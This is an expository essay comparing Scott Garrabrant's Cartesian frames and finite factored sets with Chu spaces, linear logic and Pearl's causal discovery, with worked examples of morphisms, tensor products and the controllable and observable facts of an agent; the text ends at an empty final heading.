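# Cartesian Frames and Finite Factored Sets Compared with Chu Spaces and Causal Discovery

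## The two frameworks and the mathematics they are compared with

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are two mathematical frameworks for describing agents, their options and the order in which things happen. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published both within eight months. A Cartesian frame splits a situation into an agent and an environment and records which world results from each combination of the two. A finite factored set represents a finite set of possibilities as all the combinations of independent coordinates. The coordinates that each variable depends on then determine an order in time among the variables. Both frameworks are closely related to older mathematics. Category theorists already knew the object behind Cartesian frames as the Chu space. Garrabrant first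 used factored sets to infer causal order from statistics, a problem for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already developed a theory.

Garrabrant posted his essays on Cartesian frames in October 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for informal research, and gave a talk on finite factored sets in May 2021. Papers on both came out in September 2021. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) set out factored sets with full proofs, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the Cartesian frames framework to philosophers interested in decision theory. In December 2024, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recast factored sets in the ordinary language of random variables and compared them directly with causal graphs.

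### Agents inside the world, and time without given variables

The motivation for both frameworks goes back to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems. It observes that traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment. Such an agent knows how its actions map to results, can model the environment in every detail, and doesn't need to reason about itself. An agent that is part of the world has none of these advantages. Its models have to fit inside the world they describe, and it is a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other.

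Garrabrant's first post on frames, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, takes up two of these difficulties: the usual models treat "agent" and "environment" as primitive, and they assume one fixed way of carving the world into variables. He starts instead from a set W of possible worlds, seen from nobody's point of view, and adds the point of view afterwards. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that sends each pair (a, e) to a world in W. When the sets are finite this is a matrix. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who must choose a road without control of the weather, where the "worlds" are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

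| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The definition does not mention time, sensors, outputs or an agent that persists from one moment to the next. Garrabrant wanted to derive those notions from the pattern of the matrix. The theory covers only what the driver could do, not what she ought to do. The same worlds admit many frames. For example, one frame may treat a company as the agent, while another treats its sales department as the agent and the rest of the company as part of the environment. In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk on 25 October 2020, Garrabrant (2020) named three conceptual sources: game theory, Pearl's *Causality*, and Marcus Hutter's cybernetic agent model, in which agent and environment exchange actions and observations in turn.

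Garrabrant was not satisfied with Cartesian frames, and explained why to Daniel Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (June 2021), an episode of the research podcast AXRP. Frames took the function from pairs (a, e) to worlds as given, but it seemed to him to rest on something more basic. The set of pairs is a product, so one can change a and leave e alone. He wanted to know what that independence consists of before anyone has named an agent or an environment, and this question led him to factored sets.

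A second worry was that causal arrows can form loops. Suppose a Go player predicts what will follow a move and then plays it. If the prediction is a simplified copy of what will happen, it seems natural to draw an arrow from the event to the prediction. But the prediction influences the move and the move influences the event, so the arrows form a loop, which Pearl's diagrams forbid. Garrabrant proposed not drawing the first arrow that way. He argued that a coarse description of an event should never count as later than a detailed description of the same event, because whatever determines the details also determines the coarse description. Filan objected that predictions can be wrong, in which case they are not functions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that strict determinism still appears in high-level models, where two calculators running the same sum count as giving the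 same answer. He added that determinism was perhaps not his real disagreement with Pearl.

Garrabrant told Filan that the real disagreement was about whether a variable is anything more than the information it carries. A causal diagram can show Y depending on X but not on X′, even if X′ is an exact copy of X. Garrabrant holds that there is no such difference between X and X′. He therefore treats a variable as a partition, which is a division of the set of possibilities into non-overlapping parts, and the parts are the variable's values. For the four two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, the variable "first bit" is the partition into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and "do the bits agree?" is the partition into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. Renaming the values doesn't change the variable. A set of four possibilities has 15 partitions, and each counts equally as a variable.

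Pearl's method starts from a list of variables and their joint probabilities, and Garrabrant argued that much of the inference is already done in choosing the list. He gave the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom, and who may reason soundly afterward but still rely on a bad division of the case into causes and effects. Garrabrant proposed starting with only a set of outcomes and their probabilities, and considering every partition of the set at once. Many of these partitions are deterministic functions of others, just as whether two bits agree is a function of the bits. The part of Pearl's theory he had in mind works poorly with such deterministic relationships.

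A factored set is a set with a chosen group of partitions, called factors, that work as coordinates, so each combination of their values picks out exactly one element. For example, the set of two-bit strings can be factored into the first bit and the second bit. The first bit then depends on one factor, and whether the bits agree depends on both, so the first bit comes before agreement. If the factors are instead the first bit and agreement, the second bit depends on both and comes after them. Order in time therefore depends on the choice of factors, and inferring it from data means finding the order relations that hold under every choice that fits the data.

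### Causal graphs and what data can settle

Garrabrant compares his work with a narrow part of Pearl's, chapter 2 of *Causality*, which covers inferring causes from observed statistics alone. He mostly leaves out Pearl's wider theory of interventions and counterfactuals.

That chapter is based on conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X does not change the probabilities for Y. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) for all x, y and z with P(z) > 0. Garrabrant uses the equivalent form P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z), which avoids division by zero.

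In a causal graph, the nodes are variables, the arrows represent direct causal influence, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A probability distribution over the variables fits the graph when each variable depends directly only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. For the graph X → Y → Z, this means P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y).

Pearl's rule for reading independences off such a graph is d-separation. It rests on three patterns of two arrows.

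- In a chain, X → Y → Z, influence runs through the middle. Rain wets the pavement and the wet pavement makes people slip. If the pavement's state is known and rain has no other route to slipping, news of rain adds nothing. X and Z are dependent in general and independent given Y.
- In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the middle is a common cause. Air pressure moves the barometer and brings the storm. Here too the outer variables are dependent in general and independent once Y is known.
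- In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the middle is a common effect, and the behaviour reverses. Toss two coins separately and let Y be whether they match. The coins are independent. Given that they match, one coin reveals the other.

A set of known variables blocks a longer path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider where neither it nor anything downstream of it is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. By a classical theorem, a set d-separates two variables if and only if they are independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

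But data come from a single distribution, and inferring a graph from it requires assumptions. The Markov condition requires every d-separation in the graph to be an independence in the data. Equivalently, each variable must be independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given its parents. This condition alone rules out too little, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no d-separations and so satisfies it for any data. The faithfulness condition adds the converse, that every independence in the data is a d-separation in the graph. A graph that meets both conditions is commonly called a perfect map, and Garrabrant and colleagues use this term in the 2024 paper.

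The coins show how faithfulness can fail. If both are fair, whether they match is independent of each coin on its own, even though the graph has an arrow from each coin to the match. If each coin instead lands heads 60 per cent of the time, both independences disappear, because the chance of a match is 0.6 when a given coin shows heads and 0.4 when it shows tails. Garrabrant told Filan that probabilities of exactly one half are special coincidences of this sort, which his own framework and Pearl's both set aside.

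Causal discovery is the search for causal graphs that fit data. *Operational equivalence and causal structure* (2025), a paper on the foundations of physics, describes the standard procedure. An algorithm takes a list of conditional and unconditional independences and returns a graph that implies the same list under the Markov condition. Probabilities affect the result only through these independences, and several graphs often imply the same list. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain and the fork X ← Y → Z all make X and Z independent given Y, so no test of independence can tell them apart. The collider X → Y ← Z implies a different list, so a researcher who finds it can orient both arrows. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Causal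 discovery therefore produces an equivalence class of graphs, in which the direction of some arrows is settled and that of others is not.

The joint distribution of two variables does not determine which one causes the other. Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of days, and the pavement is wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Then the pavement is wet on 42 per cent of all days, and it rains on about 86 per cent of wet-pavement days and 7 per cent of dry-pavement days. A model in which the pavement is wet first, with probability 0.42, and its state causes rain with those two probabilities gives the same joint distribution, so it fits the data equally well. Choosing between the models requires an experiment, outside knowledge, or a further assumption about how causes produce their effects.

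### Two overlaps and how to judge them

Garrabrant stated in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that Cartesian frames are mathematically identical to Chu spaces. He said he gave them a new name because interpreting them in terms of agency leads to different mathematical questions. Whether those questions had good answers remains unsettled.

The overlap with Pearl's work is less clear-cut, partly because Garrabrant's description of it changed. In 2021 he called his central relation an analogue of d-separation, credited Pearl with the inspiration, and stressed how different the formalism was. In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues went further, claiming that their main theorem generalizes the classical theorem about d-separation. They also noted that Pearl's structural causal models are similar in making every variable a function of independent background variables, which correspond to the factors.

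One reader of the 2021 talk noted a connection to an existing method for inferring which of two numerical variables causes the other. The method fits a line and checks whether the error is independent of the supposed cause. Another reader doubted that the order in a factored set was causal in any ordinary sense. Garrabrant told Filan that he was not especially scholarly and found it hard to work out what other people had already done.

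"Is it new?" is too blunt a question for material like this, since an old object can carry a new theorem and a new object can restate an old one. Six narrower questions do better:

1. Is the object old? It is if earlier work defined the same data and the same rule for when two instances count as equal.
2. Is the theorem old? It is if someone had already proved it, or if a change of vocabulary turns it into a known result.
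3. Is only the interpretation new? Then the mathematics stands where it stood, and the gain, if there is one, lies in what the new reading leads people to ask.
4. Is there a new definition on an old object? Chu spaces and finite products have many properties, and a framework may single out one that nobody had thought worth a name.
5. Is there a new theorem, one that does not follow from known results by translation?
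6. Does it solve a problem posed outside the framework? The direction of influence between two variables is such a problem, because statisticians were working on it before factored sets existed.

The last is the hardest to pass and not entirely fair to Garrabrant's aims. He told Filan that he expected to use probability little in future and cared most about applications to modelling agents, where he hoped factored sets could replace diagrams of arrows.

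## Cartesian frames as Chu spaces

Cartesian frames and Chu spaces match exactly because they share both the matrix and the rule for comparing two matrices. The matrix alone would be weak evidence that they are the same thing, since any table with rows and columns is a function of two arguments.

### Morphisms

Write C = (A, E, ·) for a frame with options A, environment states E, and a world a · e for each pair. Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be a second frame over the same set of worlds. A morphism from C to D consists of two functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

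a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps the options of C to those of D, while h maps the environment of D to that of C. They go in opposite directions because an option a of C and a state f of D belong to different matrices, so neither matrix has an entry for the pair. One can either use h to translate f into E and look up the entry for a and h(f) in C, or use g to translate a into B and look up the entry for g(a) and f in D. The condition requires both entries to be the same world.

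Suppose the driver who chose between the seaside road and the highway gains a third option, a country road. Let x, y and z stand for how much she likes it in each kind of weather:

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | x | y | z |

We get a morphism from the old frame to this one if g sends each old road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. The condition then amounts to six equations: 1 = 1, 5 = 5 and 7 = 7 for the seaside road, and 5 = 5 three times for the highway. The values of x, y and z do not matter, because g sends nothing to the country road.

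A morphism in the other direction must send the country road to one of the old roads. If it sends the seaside road to itself, it must also send each kind of weather to itself, since the seaside road has a different value in each. The country road must then have the same values as one of the old roads. If it sends the seaside road to the highway instead, it must send every kind of weather to cloudy, the only weather in which the seaside road is worth 5, and the country road must also be worth 5 there. In both cases y must be 5, so no morphism back exists if she values the country road at 6 under cloud.

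Two successive morphisms combine into a third, so the frames over W form a category, a collection of objects with composable arrows between them. Garrabrant labels this category Chu(W) in his slides.

His second post, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, gives two readings of a morphism in terms of agents. In the first, the morphism is an interface that lets the agent of C play in the environment of D. The agent picks a, the environment picks f, and the resulting world is the common value of a · h(f) and g(a) ⋆ f. The agent cannot distinguish this from playing against h(f) in its own frame, and the environment cannot distinguish it from playing against g(a).

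The second reading is that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Garrabrant's example is a student who can study for a test or ignore it. If she ignores it, she is certain to get a C+. If she studies, she may oversleep and do badly, and otherwise her grade depends on whether the teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have copied someone's answers for a guaranteed A+, which adds a row to her matrix. If she learned today that the teacher is demanding, her matrix would lose a column. There is a morphism from her present frame to each of these two frames, so she is stronger in both. There is no morphism between those two frames in either direction, so the theory does not rank them.

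An agent can be stronger because it has more options or because it faces fewer threats, and Garrabrant found a case where each of two frames is stronger in one of these ways. Suppose that an agreement comes about only if the agent and the environment both opt for it. This frame has two rows and two columns, with "agreement" in one cell and "no agreement" in the other three. There are morphisms in both directions between it and a frame with the single cell "no agreement". The small frame is what remains of the large one after the agent commits to refusing, so the large frame's agent has more options. It is also what remains after the environment commits to refusing, so the small frame's agent has fewer environments to worry about. Garrabrant concluded that his phrase "at least as strong" conflates the two kinds of strength. He also knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a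 morphism exists between two frames, and conjectured that the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm.

### Duplicate rows and columns

Morphisms in both directions are therefore not enough to call two frames the same. Garrabrant uses a stricter standard, biextensional equivalence, which ignores only duplicate rows and duplicate columns. It counts two options as one if they lead to the same world in every state of the environment, and two states as one if they lead to the same world for every option.

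If the driver in the original two-road frame can't take the seaside road, her matrix is the single row 5, 5, 5. Its three columns are identical, so they merge into a single cell containing 5, and the weather no longer makes any difference to her. With the seaside road available, the columns differ in their top entries and nothing merges. The matrix left after merging duplicates is the frame's biextensional collapse. Two finite frames are equivalent when their collapses agree up to the order and names of the rows and columns.

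Equivalence can also be defined through morphisms, without deleting anything. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are homotopic if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. C and D are equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions and each round trip is homotopic to the identity. For the driver with only the highway, there are morphisms to the one-cell frame and back, with the single state of the small frame standing for cloudy weather. The round trip turns every kind of weather into cloudy, but it is still homotopic to the identity because all the columns are equal. The agreement example fails this test because its round trip turns both of the agent's options into refusal, and an agent that always refuses can't produce the cell where the agreement comes about.

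Both definitions predate Garrabrant's work. Chu-space theorists call a matrix extensional when it has no repeated columns, separable when it has no repeated rows, and biextensional when it has neither. Garrabrant wrote in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* that this post and the next one, on equivalence, would mostly present standard facts.

### The dual

Swapping the agent with the environment transposes the matrix, and swapping them again restores the original. In the transposed frame, C\*, the weather is the agent, with three options, and the driver's two roads are the environment's possible states. A morphism from C to D becomes a morphism from D\* to C\*, with g and h swapped.

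Garrabrant interprets the transpose as swapping choice and uncertainty. It swaps the "could" in "I could take the highway" with the "could" in "it could rain". With probabilities added, it also swaps a deliberately randomized strategy with uncertainty about the world. He concedes that the swap "may be doing something weird", because people may not mean the same thing by "possible" in the two cases. The agent and the environment have symmetric roles in the mathematics, which does not explain why only the agent deliberates.

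This symmetry is less of a problem in older uses of the same matrices, because neither side represents an agent that deliberates. In *Chu spaces, simple examples*, a page on the category theory wiki nLab, the rows are objects, the columns are attributes, and each cell records whether the object has the attribute. The dual lists, for each attribute, the objects that have it.

### Sum, product, tensor and par

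Garrabrant took his symbols for combining frames from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In ordinary logic, an argument can use a premise any number of times, but in linear logic each use consumes the premise. For example, if one coin buys tea and one coin buys coffee, it doesn't follow that one coin buys both. Because of this restriction, linear logic has two versions of "and" and two of "or". Transposing a frame corresponds to "not".

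| Operation | Agent's options | Environment's states | Role in linear logic | Reading in terms of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, C ⊕ D | an option of C or an option of D | a state of C together with a state of D | "or", where the supplier decides which | the agent chooses which situation to be in |
| Product, C & D | an option of C together with an option of D | a state of C or a state of D | "and", where the user picks one of the two | the agent prepares for both and the environment chooses |
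| Tensor, C ⊗ D | an option of C together with an option of D | a morphism from C to D\* | "and", with both supplied at once | the two agents act as a team |
| Par, C ⅋ D | a morphism from C\* to D | a state of C together with a state of D | the dual of tensor, used to define implication | the two environments act as a team |

Textbooks often explain "with", the connective &, as a menu from which the customer chooses. In the product of two frames, the agent corresponds to the kitchen, which has to be ready to make either soup or salad because the customer chooses between them. Garrabrant's product and sum can look swapped if the agent is taken for the customer, since the agent does not choose in the product.

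Garrabrant's slides show the product with an umbrella. One frame has a single state, rain, and two options, to carry an umbrella or not. The other has the same options and the single state sun. Their product is this frame:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
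| carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The product has one row for each policy, which pairs a choice for rain with a choice for sun. It therefore represents an agent that sees the weather before acting, an idea Garrabrant later turned into a definition of observation. The sum of the same two frames has four rows and only one column. Its agent decides both whether it rains and whether to carry the umbrella, so it can choose any of the four worlds.

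When both frames have several states, the sum also has a more complicated environment. In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca can play chess or put her plate on the board and have lunch. If the chess frame and the lunch frame each have two options and two states, the sum has four options and four states, because each state has to specify what will happen if she plays and if she eats. The agent of a sum is the weakest one that is at least as strong as both original agents, and the agent of a product is the strongest one that is no stronger than either. Category theorists define sums and products by these properties in every category.

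The tensor is harder to compute because its states are morphisms. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a button, and a world records exactly who pressed. In Ann's frame the options are hers and the states are Ben's choices, and in Ben's frame it is the other way round. The tensor has four options, one for each combination of their choices. A state of the tensor specifies which state of Ben's environment each of Ann's choices produces, and which state of Ann's environment each of Ben's choices produces. These two assignments must give the same world for every pair of choices. Since the world records both presses, this is possible only if each assignment matches every choice to the state in which that choice was made. The tensor therefore has a single state, so Ann and Ben together fully control the outcome.

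Now let a world record less, only whether a lamp is on, and let the lamp light only if both press. Each frame has "on" in one cell and "off" in the other three. Working through the condition again gives two states:

| | state 1 | state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both press | on | off |
| only Ann presses | off | off |
| only Ben presses | off | off |
| neither presses | off | off |

The first state is the real situation. In the second, Ann and Ben are each in the situation they would be in if the other had not pressed, whatever the other does. This looks like a lamp with no power, though neither original frame included that possibility. The condition can't exclude this state because the two frames no longer contain enough information to show that they describe the same pair of buttons.

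Garrabrant calls such additions spurious environments. In the outline to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he announced variants of sum and tensor that can remove some of them. The tensor variant keeps only some of the states, provided each original agent's frame can still be recovered up to equivalence. More than one choice of states may meet this condition, so the two frames alone do not determine the result. Linear logic has no connective of this kind, so here the agent reading did lead to a definition beyond the standard ones.

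Another limitation of the tensor is that combining Ann's frame with itself gives a frame with options but no states. This makes sense for teams, because one copy of Ann could press while the other refrains, and no world could satisfy both.

The par of two frames is the transpose of the tensor of their transposes. In the version where a world records who pressed, Ann and Ben are each other's environments. Together the two environments control everything, so the agent of the par has one option and no influence. If a third person, Carl, also has a button and the world records his presses too, the agent of the par has no options. Ann's environment can include Carl pressing while Ben's includes Carl not pressing, and no option could yield a world that fits both. Any fact that neither agent settles has the same effect, so the agent of the par has no options in most everyday examples. Garrabrant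 did not expect to use par often.

In linear logic par matters more, because "C yields D", written C ⊸ D, is the par of C\* and D. For frames, the options of C ⊸ D are the morphisms from C to D. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes this frame as D with a C-shaped hole in it. An example is a football team with one player missing. The team's options are the ways it could use a player, and its environment has to supply both the player and an opponent.

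### From duality to concurrent processes

Michael Barr, a mathematician at McGill University, and his student Po-Hsiang Chu arrived at the construction while Barr was studying duality. Barr wanted categories in which every object has a dual, the dual of the dual is the original object, and the morphisms between two objects themselves form an object. He called these categories star-autonomous. Chu's master's thesis, included as an appendix to Barr's 1979 book on the subject, showed how to build one from a much more general kind of category. Applied to the category of sets, the construction gives the matrices and morphisms described above. Barr later traced the idea to George Mackey's work in the 1940s on pairs of vector spaces linked by a numerical pairing.

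Girard's linear logic appeared eight years after Barr's book. In 1989 Robert Seely pointed out that star-autonomous categories model this logic, with operations on objects interpreting the connectives. The close fit between frames and linear logic therefore predates Garrabrant's work by three decades and does not come from the idea of an agent.

Mathematicians began to study the case of plain sets for its own sake only in the 1990s. One attraction was that many familiar structures fit into it. A topological space becomes a matrix of zeros and ones with a row for each point and a column for each open set, where 1 means that the point lies in the set. The morphism condition then requires that g(a) lie in the open set f exactly when a lies in h(f). So h(f) must be the set of all points that g sends into f, and it must be open. This is the usual definition of a continuous function. Vaughan Pratt,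 a computer scientist at Stanford University, proved much broader results of this kind. For example, groups and the maps between them can be represented using matrices whose entries take eight possible values.

Pratt also used Chu spaces to describe concurrent processes, in which several things can happen at once. The rows are events, the columns are states of the process, and a cell shows whether the event has happened by that state. Two independent events a and b give four columns: neither has happened, only a, only b, or both. If b has to wait for a, the column with only b disappears:

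| | start | after a | after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An order in time thus appears as a missing column. This is close to Garrabrant's hope of deriving time from the pattern of a matrix, except that Pratt's rows are events and Garrabrant's are actions an agent might take.

### Rows and columns as two parties

Some earlier work also treated the two sides as parties that interact. About a decade before Garrabrant's posts, the computer scientist Samson Abramsky represented physical systems as Chu spaces. His rows are the states of a system, his columns are yes-or-no measurements, and each entry is the probability of a yes. In quantum mechanics, vectors that differ only by a constant factor give identical rows, so the collapse merges them, just as physicists count them as one state. Abramsky designed the representation so that its morphisms correspond exactly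 to the symmetries of quantum theory. He found that it still works when the probabilities are reduced to three values, but not under the usual reduction to two. The only party who could be said to choose is the experimenter, who is on the side of the columns.

A closer precedent is Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher's 1991 model of linear logic, in which the same triples are called games. One set contains the player's strategies, the other contains the opponent's, and the function gives the outcome, which can belong to any fixed set. The sum is a game in which the player decides which of two games to play, and in the product the opponent decides. Garrabrant interprets the two operations in the same way, with "agent" and "environment" in place of "player" and "opponent". He compared frames to the matrices of game theory in his first post.

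Garrabrant identified Cartesian frames with Chu spaces from the start, writing in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* on 22 October 2020 that they "are exactly Chu spaces". Four days later, in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, he wrote that the object "(but not the philosophical interpretation)" was already studied under that name, and referred readers to Pratt's guide to the literature. In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues also write that the framework "uses the mathematics of Chu spaces". It is less clear who first noticed the identity. Garrabrant had been developing the ideas for about a year, and he thanked twelve people by name for conversations about them, but he did not say whether he or one of them noticed it.

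His phrase about the philosophical interpretation is slightly too strong, because Lafont and Streicher's games had already introduced two parties, each with a set of choices that jointly fix an outcome, to the literature on Chu spaces almost thirty years earlier. Lafont and Streicher did not propose reading the entries as possible worlds or treating different matrices as different viewpoints on the same reality. A 1 in one matrix of zeros and ones need not have anything to do with a 1 in another. But if Ann's frame and Ben's frame both contain the world in which only Ann presses, they contain the same event, which appears as her choice in her frame and as his circumstances in his.

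This reading also changes which matrices are worth studying. According to *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, category theorists usually work with a very small set of possible entries, whereas a set of possible worlds is normally large. The morphism condition is harder to satisfy when there are more possible entries, and Garrabrant noted that two large frames chosen at random typically have no morphism between them. When one does exist, it is informative about how two viewpoints fit together. Garrabrant wrote in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that he hoped to pass on this perspective, more than the mathematical structure, to other researchers.

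## What an agent can ensure and what it can observe

Garrabrant treats the rows of a matrix as an agent's options and uses them to define what the agent can bring about and what it can find out. His definitions do not require the input and output channels that many formal models give an agent. He defines a fact as a set S of worlds. For example, the fact that woolly mammoths exist is the set of all worlds that contain them.

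### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

An agent can ensure S if it has an option that leads to a world in S whatever the environment does. It can prevent S if it has an option that leads to a world outside S whatever the environment does. It controls S if it can do both. For a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W:

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a in A has a · e ∈ S for every e in E}
- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a in A has a · e ∉ S for every e in E}
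- Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

So S is ensurable when some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S, and preventable when some row lies entirely outside it.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with an agent who may carry an umbrella, in rain or in sun:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| don't carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

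The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can't ensure rain, because each row contains a sunny world. It can ensure any fact that follows from one it can ensure, such as "there is an umbrella or it is raining". But it can't prevent that fact, because no row consists only of the sunny world without an umbrella. So an agent can control a fact without controlling everything that follows from it.

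Garrabrant proposes replacing outputs with controllable sets. If we model a speaker as having an output channel, we have to specify whether the output is the movement of the mouth or the words. In a Cartesian frame, the speaker can control both, along with any further effects that the environment can't disrupt.

This last condition is hard to meet. Suppose the environment has a third state, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every option then leads to the same meteor world, so every row contains it. The agent can't prevent any set that contains the meteor world or ensure any set that lacks it, so it controls nothing. It can still ensure that if there is no meteor, it has an umbrella. For this reason, Garrabrant considered treating ensurable sets as the outputs. He kept the emphasis on controllable sets and dealt with the meteor through a later operation that deletes columns,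 which represents the agent's options assuming no meteor strikes.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) restates these definitions using morphisms. The frame with a single option and one column for each world in S represents a bystander with no choices who is promised that the world will be in S. There is a morphism from this frame to C exactly when C's agent can ensure S. So if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can, which makes precise the claim that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

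The agent of a product can ensure only what it could ensure in both original frames. The agent of a sum can ensure whatever it could ensure in either, except in a degenerate case. Garrabrant at first claimed the same for controllable sets of a sum, but Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample. An agent that can guarantee outcome x but not y in one game, and y but not x in another, controls nothing in either. If it can choose which game to play, however, it controls whether x happens. Garrabrant deleted the claim, explaining that early versions of the theory had dealt only with ensurable sets.

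### Observing as being able to respond

A set S is observable if, for every two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a that satisfies two conditions for every state e of the environment:

- if a · e ∈ S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e ∉ S, then a · e = a₁ · e

Such an option a carries out the policy "do a₀ if S holds, and otherwise a₁". Here "S holds" means that S holds in the world that a itself produces, not in the worlds that a₀ or a₁ would have produced, so the policy has to be consistent with its own effects on S.

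In the two-row frame, rain is not observable. The policy "carry if it rains, otherwise don't" needs a row with an umbrella in the rain column and none in the sun column, and the frame has no such row. Adding two options, carrying only in rain and carrying only in sun, gives the product of a rain frame and a sun frame described earlier. Rain is observable in this larger frame because combining the rain entry of any row with the sun entry of any other gives a row already in the frame.

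| Fact | With two options | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| there is an umbrella | controllable | controllable |
| it is raining | neither | observable |
| there is an umbrella exactly when it rains | neither | controllable |

Nothing in the matrix distinguishes the agent's real actions from policies built from them. It is natural to treat "carry" and "don't carry" as the actions and the two new options as policies. Garrabrant pointed out that one could equally start from "match the weather" and "do the opposite", so that always carrying becomes the conditional policy of matching in rain and doing the opposite in sun.

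The product also gives a second definition of observability. S is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to the product of two frames, one whose worlds all lie in S and one whose worlds all lie outside S. So an agent that can observe rain splits into one agent that decides what to do in rain and another that decides what to do in sun.

An agent that can observe S and T can also observe "S or T". To do a₀ if either holds and a₁ otherwise, it forms the option "a₀ if T, otherwise a₁", then does a₀ if S and takes that option otherwise. It can observe "not S" by swapping a₀ and a₁ in the policy for S. The agent can therefore observe everything that follows from the facts it observes, so the theory cannot represent an agent that fails to work out what its observations imply.

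### Why no fact is both controllable and observable

Suppose the environment has at least one state, and some set S is both controllable and observable. Since the agent can prevent S, it has an option a₀ that never leads to S. Since it can ensure S, it has an option a₁ that always does. Because S is observable, the agent also has an option a that matches a₀ when S holds and a₁ when it doesn't.

For any state e, if the world a · e lies in S, it equals a₀ · e, which lies outside S. If a · e lies outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which lies in S. Both cases are contradictory, so no set can be both controllable and observable when the environment has at least one state. If the environment has no states and the agent has at least one option, every condition holds vacuously and every set is both.

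In the umbrella example, the impossible policy is "if I have an umbrella, don't carry one; if I don't have one, carry one". No extra option could implement it.

The same argument works within a single column. If S is observable, no column can contain both a world in S and a world outside it, because the agent could then try to make S false if it holds and true if it doesn't. The environment alone therefore determines whether S holds. A fact that is both observable and ensurable is thus inevitable, because the row that ensures S puts a world in S in every column, so every column lies entirely in S.

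Observability requires both uniform columns and a rich enough set of options. In the two-row umbrella frame, the environment settles the weather, but the agent can't respond to it, so rain isn't observable. But adding options can destroy observability. If the agent with four options gains a fifth that always produces rain and an umbrella, the sun column contains a rainy world, and rain is no longer observable. Rain isn't controllable either, because the agent can't prevent it in the rain column.

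Rohin Shah summarised Garrabrant's posts for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He already liked the idea that observing a fact means being able to base decisions on it, but the requirement that the environment have complete control over an observable fact was new to him.

This notion of observation doesn't involve signals or beliefs, which leads to some odd results. A bystander with only one option can observe everything, since a₀ and a₁ are always the same option. An agent that simply picks the world can observe only trivial facts. In the meteor example, the agent doesn't exist in the world where the meteor strikes, but it can still observe whether the meteor strikes, because its options make no difference in that world. Garrabrant acknowledged that this is counterintuitive. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he said that the closest thing to an input in his framework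 is the answer to "What can I condition my choices on?"

The frame describes a person before she chooses whether to carry an umbrella, so seeing it in her hand afterward doesn't count as observing it. Garrabrant took the theorem as a hint of time, with the facts an agent can observe coming before the facts it can control. If the options cover a whole year, the agent can observe only what it can respond to from the start. News that arrives in March is not observable, because what the agent does in January can't depend on it.

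A fact that an agent can see may still not be observable in the formal sense. In a version of Newcomb's problem due to Gary Drescher, a predictor puts a large sum in a transparent box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the box full, will take it alone and leave a smaller sum behind. If the predictor is always right, the agent's policy determines whether the box is full, so the agent controls the contents and can't observe them.

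Garrabrant reached the same conclusion in his 2021 paper on factored sets, using a modified definition. Under this definition, an agent observes an event if its choice has no effect on whether the event happens, and no effect on anything it cares about when the event doesn't happen. The agent can then safely assume that the event happens. The umbrella carrier with four options doesn't meet this definition for rain, because its choice also matters when it's sunny. Only the part of the carrier that decides what to do in rain meets it.

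### Effectivity functions and information sets

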